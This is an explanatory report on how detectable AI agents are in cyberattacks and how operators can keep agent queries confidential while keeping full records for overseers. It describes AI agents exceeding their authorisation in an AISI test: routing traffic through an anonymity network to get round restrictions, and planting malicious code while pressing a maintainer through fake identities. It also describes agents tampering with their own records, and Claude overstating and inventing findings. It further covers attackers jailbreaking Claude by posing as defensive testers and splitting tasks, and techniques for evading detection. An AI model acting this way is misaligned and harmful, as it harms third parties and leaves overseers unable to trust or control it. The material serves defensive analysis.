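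The attackers hid their purpose from the model by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. This worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic's announcement originally said thousands per second, which the company corrected the next day. Several requests a second is too fast for a person typing commands but ordinary for software. Anthropic cites the pace as evidence that the AI was working largely by itself, and estimates that it did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic does not say that the pace is what first revealed the campaign.

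Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. Its report gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate how long the group went unnoticed. The report also doesn't mention whether any target had noticed the intruders. The case is therefore good evidence that a model provider can detect an attack spread across many victims, but weak evidence that the victims could have detected it themselves.

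An attacker can also run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, where the provider that caught this campaign could not monitor its use. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that autonomous attacks on weakly defended company networks no longer require one of a few closed models. The Decoder reports that open models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on AISI's simulated networks.

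### The probing of METR

In a post about its security, METR (2026) describes an attack that someone warned it about in early May 2026. The attackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR observed them systematically probing its public-facing systems, using agents heavily to search for weaknesses. They also tried to trick its staff. After the warning, METR switched off nearly all its public services and internal access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

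During the same period, one of METR's public services had a flaw that exposed unpublished evaluation data, some of it sensitive. The attackers had briefly probed this service before METR knew about them, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or obtained anything non-public. METR took the service down when it first responded to the attackers and restored it a few days later, still unaware of the flaw. An independent security researcher then found and reported it.

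METR thus depended on outsiders both to warn it and to tell it about the flaw. Its monitoring had also failed in a much larger incident that began in March, when an attacker stole a key for using public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The attacker didn't hide this usage especially well, but METR often runs very large experiments, so heavy traffic and strange errors looked normal. The credits were also free, so no bill or spending limit drew attention to them.

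### Are agents too conspicuous to be a serious threat?

Some security experts expect agents to give themselves away. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Cisco Talos argues that automation exposes attackers because AI systems have to interact with a target to get the context they need. Agents kept triggering honeypots in Liu and colleagues' networks, which supports this view. Attempts to hide can also backfire. Browser stealth modes made some agents easier to recognise.

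AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. One agent, running on Claude Mythos 5, sent traffic through an anonymity network to get around restrictions on a website. That traffic set off AISI's alert on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour.

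But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. By the time of the alert, an agent had tried to put malicious code into a public software project and had created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring eventually caught the agent, which had been active for up to three days by then. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test as it ran.

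Whether an agent is easy to notice also depends on the defender's tools. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, agents attacked a separate copy of the institute's research platform that had the same detection systems as the live one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use credentials. The most capable models found a way to other users' data, and one of them did it for less than £150.

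The laboratory evidence that agents are noisy mostly describes their default behavior. StealthBench gave its agents no instruction to be discreet, and agents in another experiment mostly obeyed when researchers told them to conceal which model they were running on. An attacker might therefore get a quieter agent just by telling it to be quiet, though Irregular's evasion scores suggest that the latest models still often fail when evasion is the task.

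### Can a fast agent finish before anyone responds?

A second view is that an agent's speed makes up for its lack of stealth. To see when this holds, suppose each action has a probability p of raising an alert that someone acts on. The agent then takes 1/p actions on average up to that alert, whether they last an hour or a month. If it works at s actions an hour and defenders need R hours to stop it, its average total is

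1/p + sR.

The table again uses invented numbers. The slow agent takes ten actions an hour and the fast one takes two a second.

| Agent | Chance of an alert per action | Total actions if stopping it takes an hour | Total actions if stopping it takes a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 in 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,000 |
| Slow, stealthier | 1 in 10,000 | 10,010 | 10,000 |
| Fast | 1 in 1,000 | 8,200 | 1,120 |
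| Fast, stealthier | 1 in 10,000 | 17,200 | 10,120 |

Making the fast agent ten times as stealthy only about doubles what it gets done if defenders take an hour to respond, but multiplies it by nine if they take a minute. Faster response therefore removes most of the advantage of speed and leaves stealth as the attacker's main way to gain time. The model assumes that speed itself raises no suspicion, which favors the fast agent.

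In the examples in Anthropic's report, the AI worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and for two to six hours to extract and sort a database. Human operators spent at most 20 minutes reviewing each stage. A security team that checked its alerts once a day could easily miss both the break-in and the extraction while they were happening. Hugging Face noticed its intruders while they were still active, but only after they had taken data.

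Governments and researchers are trying to speed up defence in response. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) describes a US Army pilot project for agents that detect and counter attacks that move too fast for human analysts. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, call for a real-time monitoring strategy in the European Union. *What sandbox-breaking AI swarms reveal about tomorrow's cyber threats*, an episode of the Cisco researchers' podcast Talos Takes, suggests that defenders may need to decide faster. This is compatible with Cisco Talos's argument that agents are conspicuous, because a defender can see an attack and still respond too late.

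An automatic defence system that acts within a minute will also act on false alarms. The Army wants its agents to distinguish real threats from false positives, and it asks for a master off switch and a way to undo the agents' actions.

An agent may also go unnoticed because nobody reads the alerts. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that most alerts in real companies never get reviewed, so it doubts that real networks will be much harder for models than AISI's undefended ones. METR's stolen key fits this argument well, since three weeks of very heavy use went unnoticed against an unusually busy background. But this is only one case, and the thief was using METR's account, which is harder to spot than an outsider attacking a network.

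Speed also mattered less in the espionage campaign than the request rate suggests. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. People also still made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack.

### Is limited capability what keeps the risk low?

The third view is that most agents fail before detection matters. The attackers who probed METR apparently missed a real flaw that a human researcher found. In the espionage campaign, most of the roughly 30 targets seem not to have been breached. Liu and colleagues' best system failed at more than two thirds of the tasks inside their networks, partly because agents wasted effort on machines with no weakness and overlooked useful information on machines they had already taken over.

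Some sceptics go further and doubt the developers' claims about their models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. But that comparison can't show that either model is weak, and GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Agents' limited capability is less reassuring now than it was at the start of 2026, when no model had completed that simulated network. GPT-6 Astra succeeds in all of Irregular's network attack simulations. Its success did not extend to fully hardened targets, but this is a much narrower limit because many organisations are not well defended.

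Stealth also adds more to the expected loss when an agent is more capable. The slow agent in the first invented example took 3,000 records if it was conspicuous and 49,000 if it was stealthy. If it has a 5% chance of getting into the database, stealth raises the expected loss from 150 records to 2,450. If it has an 80% chance, stealth raises the expected loss from 2,400 to 39,200. A low success rate today is therefore a reason to expect little harm from stealthy agents today, but as agents get better at breaking in, each extra hour unnoticed will add more to the expected loss.

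## How can an operator keep an agent's queries confidential without hiding the agent from its overseers?

A lack of visible traces gives an attacker more time, but it can also protect someone with a legitimate reason for secrecy, such as a law firm preparing a client's takeover bid. The firm wants to stop outsiders from working out what its agent is researching, but it needs its own complete record of the agent's actions in case the agent goes beyond its task.

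### Where operational security comes from

Operational security (OPSEC) got its name and method in the Vietnam War. By the summer of 1966, American bombing was doing less damage than expected, and commanders suspected that the enemy was getting advance warning. *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, describes the investigation that followed. Officials doubted that North Vietnam could break the best American codes or had enough spies to learn of every operation, so they concluded that US forces were giving themselves away.

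The Purple Dragon teams studied each operation from the enemy's point of view, from planning through completion, and paid special attention to details that seemed trivial. Air traffic control was one likely source of leaks about B-52 bomber raids. International rules required a flight plan for each aircraft, and control centres then sent neighbouring centres a notice of the aircraft's altitude, route and times. These notices kept other aircraft safe but also revealed where the bombers would be.

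In December 1966, two North Vietnamese stations warned of 34% of B-52 strikes, on average eight and a half hours ahead. By April 1967, after commanders adopted the teams' recommendations, the stations warned of only 5%, with less than half an hour's notice on average. These figures cover only the two stations that the NSA had identified, and North Vietnam may have sent other warnings that the NSA missed.

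The teams did not recommend fixing every leak. Enemy radar could already detect fighter-bombers on their way to attack North Vietnam, so changing how crews communicated with refuelling aircraft would have complicated the missions without shortening the enemy's warning much.

The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 298* (NSDD-298, 1988) required US agencies with sensitive national security work to run operations security (OPSEC) programmes. It sets out five steps: identify critical information, analyse threats, analyse vulnerabilities, assess risks and apply countermeasures. The process deals with evidence that is not itself secret but that an adversary can piece together. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff's *The National OPSEC Program* (1990), an official guide, calls such evidence "indicators" and says the most accessible ones usually come from support work such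 as budgeting and maintenance.

A presidential memorandum extended OPSEC programmes to the whole executive branch in January 2021, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies are on the hook to increase ‘operations security’ training, education*. The Department of the Navy's training course *DON OPSEC* (2026) still teaches the five OPSEC steps.

### The five steps for a law firm's agent

Suppose the imaginary manufacturer decides to bid for its rival and asks a law firm whether competition authorities would allow the merger. The firm gives the research to an agent that runs on the firm's own machines.

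| Step | The law firm's answer |
|---|---|
| Identify critical information | The client plans to bid for this rival, and has a highest price. The firm's interest in competition law is no secret. |
| Analyse threats | The rival could prepare a defence, and traders could buy its shares. The rival can read its own website's log, while a trader would need help from someone who sees the firm's searches or traffic. |
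| Analyse vulnerabilities | The agent searches for the two companies' names together, opens the rival's investor pages and reads decisions on earlier mergers in the industry. |
| Assess risks | The visits to the rival's site matter most, because the rival has both a motive and a log. The network provider sees more sites but has less reason to look. |
| Apply countermeasures | The firm adopts the measures that are worth their cost, then checks whether they work. |

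The official guide recommends weighing the cost of a measure against the harm from a leak and the chance that an adversary will collect and use the information. If a measure lowers the chance of a leak from p₀ to p₁, and a leak would cost L, then the measure is worth up to

(p₀ − p₁)L.

Suppose a leak would add £20 million to the price of the rival, and a measure cuts the chance of a leak from 2% to 1%. The measure is then worth up to £200,000 to the firm's client. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Researchers have measured how well an observer can infer an agent's task, but those measurements don't show how often anyone tries.

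NSDD-298 leaves the decision on countermeasures to whoever is responsible for the work's success, presumably the partner in charge here. The process also requires the firm to name its adversaries, and its own supervisors are not among them. Hiding the agent's queries from the partner as well would add no protection against the rival, and it would keep anyone from noticing if the agent misbehaved.

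### How well do the published defences work?

A search engine receives the words of an agent's queries, so the most direct defence is to have the agent write less revealing ones. Laradji and colleagues found that instructing models to protect privacy had inconsistent effects, and that training worked better. They rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for completing research tasks and for writing queries that revealed little, either individually or in combination. Leakage fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, while accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. Greater confidentiality therefore did not require lower accuracy, though some of the improvement in accuracy probably came from practising the tasks.

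Jeong and colleagues had a model write decoy questions on related subjects to confuse a network provider, which sees only the names of sites. The agent researches the decoys alongside the real question, and the user receives only the real answer. The table shows how similar the observer's guesses were to the real question, using the researchers' grades for measuring the attack. The last column is the simpler grade for whether the guess described the same task.

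| Decoys | Goal | Type of source | Subject | Same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.735 | 0.52 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.615 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.645 | 0.615 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.565 | 0.59 | 0.395 | 0.175 |

The paper reports that its defences made the attack 29% less effective on average, which matches the average fall across its six measures when the agent ran five decoys. One measure, the grade for the same task, fell by 58% and pulled the average up. The other five fell by only 20% to 27%, so an observer could still often tell what kind of task the agent had.

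One decoy achieved most of the effect, and three did no better than one. Mixing all the sites into a single random order helped the observer, although it was meant to represent a stronger defence. With five decoys, mixing raised the observer's score for type of source from 0.59 to 0.695. The scores without decoys come from only 20 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Five decoys also mean researching six questions instead of one, and Jeong and colleagues only partly measured the extra cost and delay.

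Visiting fewer sites does less harm to the agent's reports. A language model rated their usefulness at 8.55 with all the sites and 8.54 with a tenth of them, while the observer's guesses became clearly less accurate. With only 2% of the sites, usefulness dropped to 7.65. Jeong and colleagues suggest having agents rely more on large general sites, such as Wikipedia, or on what the model already knows. But a law firm could hardly base its advice on Wikipedia. The figures also come from varying the number of sites, so they do not show how useful a report would be if it used only general ones.

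A website could still learn from the pages an agent opens on it, even if the agent used decoys or visited fewer sites. Liang and colleagues developed Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval to prevent this. When the agent reaches a page, the software downloads everything the page links to, whatever the agent is looking for. The agent then chooses what to read from these local copies, so its choice is not visible to the website. If the agent needs more pages, the software requests those pages together with randomly chosen ones, in random order.

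The resulting fall in the F1 of their SNOOP attack on the StackExchange questions, from 0.89 to 0.39, came almost entirely from precision, which dropped from 0.87 to 0.29. SNOOP still found 91% of the true concepts, compared with 92% before, but mixed them with many wrong ones. That may be poor protection against an observer who already suspects something. If the rival thinks a bid is likely, it only needs to see "merger" on the list.

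With this defence, the agent fetched 27.9 pages per question instead of 6.5, and the language model's working time rose from 224 to 285 seconds. Websites bear part of the extra load, and an agent that downloads every link on a page may look more like a crawler. Liang and colleagues give no figures for the quality of the agents' answers under the defence, and they do not test it against an attacker who has adapted to it. They also measure only what SNOOP's website can learn, not what a search engine could infer from the agent's queries.

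### What would perfect secrecy cost?

The law firm's agent could do most of its reading in one large legal database. The network provider would then learn little about the subject, but the database's operator would see every document the agent opened. Researchers in private information retrieval, a field of cryptography, try to solve this problem by letting a user fetch an item without revealing which one.

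*Private Information Retrieval*, first presented by Chor, Goldreich and colleagues in 1995, treats a database as a string of n bits, one of which the user wants. Perfect secrecy means that the probability of each possible query is the same whichever bit the user wants. The database's operator then learns nothing about the choice, even with unlimited computing power.

With a single server holding an n-bit database, perfect secrecy requires exchanging at least n bits, as much as downloading the whole database. The proof counts the possible conversations between user and server. There are 2ⁿ possible databases, so with fewer than 2ⁿ possible conversations, two different databases could produce the same conversation with a user who wants the first bit. That conversation must also be possible for a user who wants any other bit, or the server could rule that bit out. A user who wanted a bit on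 which the two databases differ could therefore have the same conversation with either one and reach the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them.

Downloading everything is practical for a few thousand company filings, but not for a search engine's index. If two servers hold identical copies of the database, the user can download much less. Suppose the database is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the user wants the third bit. The user picks a random set of positions, say the first and third, and sends it to one server. The user sends the other server the same set, but with the third position removed if it was there or added if it was not. In this example, that leaves only the first position.

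Each server adds up the bits in its set and replies with 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. The first server gets 1 + 1 = 2 and replies 0. The second gets 1 and replies 1. The replies differ, so the third bit must be 1. If they had been the same, it would be 0. Each server receives only a random set, which reveals nothing by itself.

This simple version saves no traffic when the documents are single bits, because the user must send each server n bits to describe its set. Chor and colleagues found a two-server scheme whose traffic grows only with the cube root of n. The simple version is efficient for long documents, because each server can use its set to combine whole documents bit by bit. With 1,000 documents of one megabyte each, the user sends 2,000 bits in total and receives two megabytes instead of downloading all 1,000.

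If the servers compare the sets they received, the difference shows exactly what the user wanted. Chor and colleagues argue that providers would be reluctant to do this because it would severely damage their reputation, as fraud would a bank's. They also advise users not to rely on that reluctance if they could lose more than the provider risks. A law firm handling a large takeover might well be in that position.

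An operator can also give up protection against a server with unlimited computing power. Chor and colleagues describe a scheme by Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky (1997) that needs only one server and much less traffic than a full download. It is secure as long as the server cannot in practice solve a certain problem in number theory.

The server's workload is another obstacle. Beimel, Ishai and Malkin (2004) note that in earlier protocols the servers' work for each retrieval grew at least in proportion to the size of the database, even when the user wanted a single bit. Intuitively, if a server could skip a record, whoever runs the server could tell that the user did not want it.

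Recent private search systems are fast enough for an agent to use. *PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) privately searches a public collection in as little as 0.098 seconds. But the server first sends the user the entire collection, so a law firm with enough storage could keep it and search it locally. The privacy guarantee also assumes that the server follows the protocol. In *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026), the protected search took 0.12 to 0.57 seconds, compared with 0.009 seconds without protection. A user would hardly notice the difference, because a complete answer took nearly six seconds anyway.

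All of these protocols need the database's operator to take part. A legal publisher might offer private retrieval to attract law firms, but the rival has no reason to offer it on its investor pages. Even with private retrieval, the database's operator can still see when and how much the firm uses the database.

### What investigators lose

A log that a curious observer can't interpret is also less useful to an investigator. In the US Education Department case, researchers worked out the agents' question from codes in the addresses the agents requested. If the agents had downloaded the whole database, their requests would not have contained those codes. The professors who looked for tipped-off investors also had to know whose filings each firm had downloaded. Private retrieval on the regulator's site would have protected both the manufacturer's law firm and anyone trading on a tip.

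Overseers lose less information when an agent attacks a site. The server has to receive a malicious request in a form it can process, so none of these defences would stop it from logging the request. However, four times as many page requests could make the malicious one harder to find. Investigators would also have more trouble working out what the agent was trying to do, or whether its earlier visits were part of the attack.

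Signed requests are a partial compromise because a site can learn which provider is behind an agent without learning what the agent is researching. A victim would then know which provider to contact, but would need that provider's records to find out why the agent made the requests.

### Complete records that outsiders can't read

In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make such records more trustworthy without publishing them. They point out that a user with a complaint may currently have to get the evidence from the company the complaint is against. Agents can also tamper with their own records, as METR found when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

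Under the proposal, an agent's provider deposits money to back specific promises, such as that an email agent will write only to people on a list. Software in the harness records every tool call. After each call, it calculates a hash of the records, a short code that changes if anyone alters them but does not reveal their contents. It signs the hash and sends it to the user. At intervals, it also publishes a hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that the provider cannot secretly edit.

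The records themselves stay with the provider. If the user claims that the agent broke a promise, the provider has three days to give the records to an independent verifier, who recalculates the hashes and checks whether the agent kept the promise. The user wins if the agent broke it, or if the records are missing or do not match the hashes.

Hua and colleagues tested the checks on three sets of agent tasks. The checks found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the harness recorded permissions and other security details in a more structured form. They wrongly flagged 6.7% and 7.4% of the runs without one, respectively. These false positive rates may be acceptable when a user already suspects a problem, but they would be a serious weakness in a routine audit. If one run in 100 contained a violation, only about one alert in ten would be correct, even with the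 more structured records.

The proposal would do little for outside victims, such as a website that an agent probed, because only people registered as claimants for a session can make a claim. The promises must also be simple enough for a program to check. A list of permitted recipients is simple enough, but a promise never to look for weaknesses in a website would be much harder to define. The proposal also assumes that the harness records the agent's actions faithfully.

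Complete records create privacy problems. For the law firm's agent, they would contain the client's plans and show which questions were decoys, so a thief who obtained them would not have to infer anything. Auditors can leak data too, as METR's exposed evaluation service showed. Some customers choose zero data retention so that their model provider keeps no such record.

The verifier also has to read the records, and a law firm may be unable to show a client's papers to an outsider without permission. Hua and colleagues mention that a provider could instead check its own records and prove cryptographically that the check was correct, but the version they built relies on a trusted verifier.

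Publishing the hashes on the blockchain creates a new trace, because each one comes with a session identifier and the number of records so far. The provider also registers the user's payout address there. Anyone could therefore see when a session was active and roughly how many actions the agent took. If the law firm used the same address each time, an observer could link its sessions and might notice a burst of work before a bid.

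The firm could avoid these problems by running the agent itself and keeping the only complete record. The partner in charge could then check everything the agent did, while the rival learned as little as possible. But anyone the agent harmed would have to ask the firm for the evidence against it.
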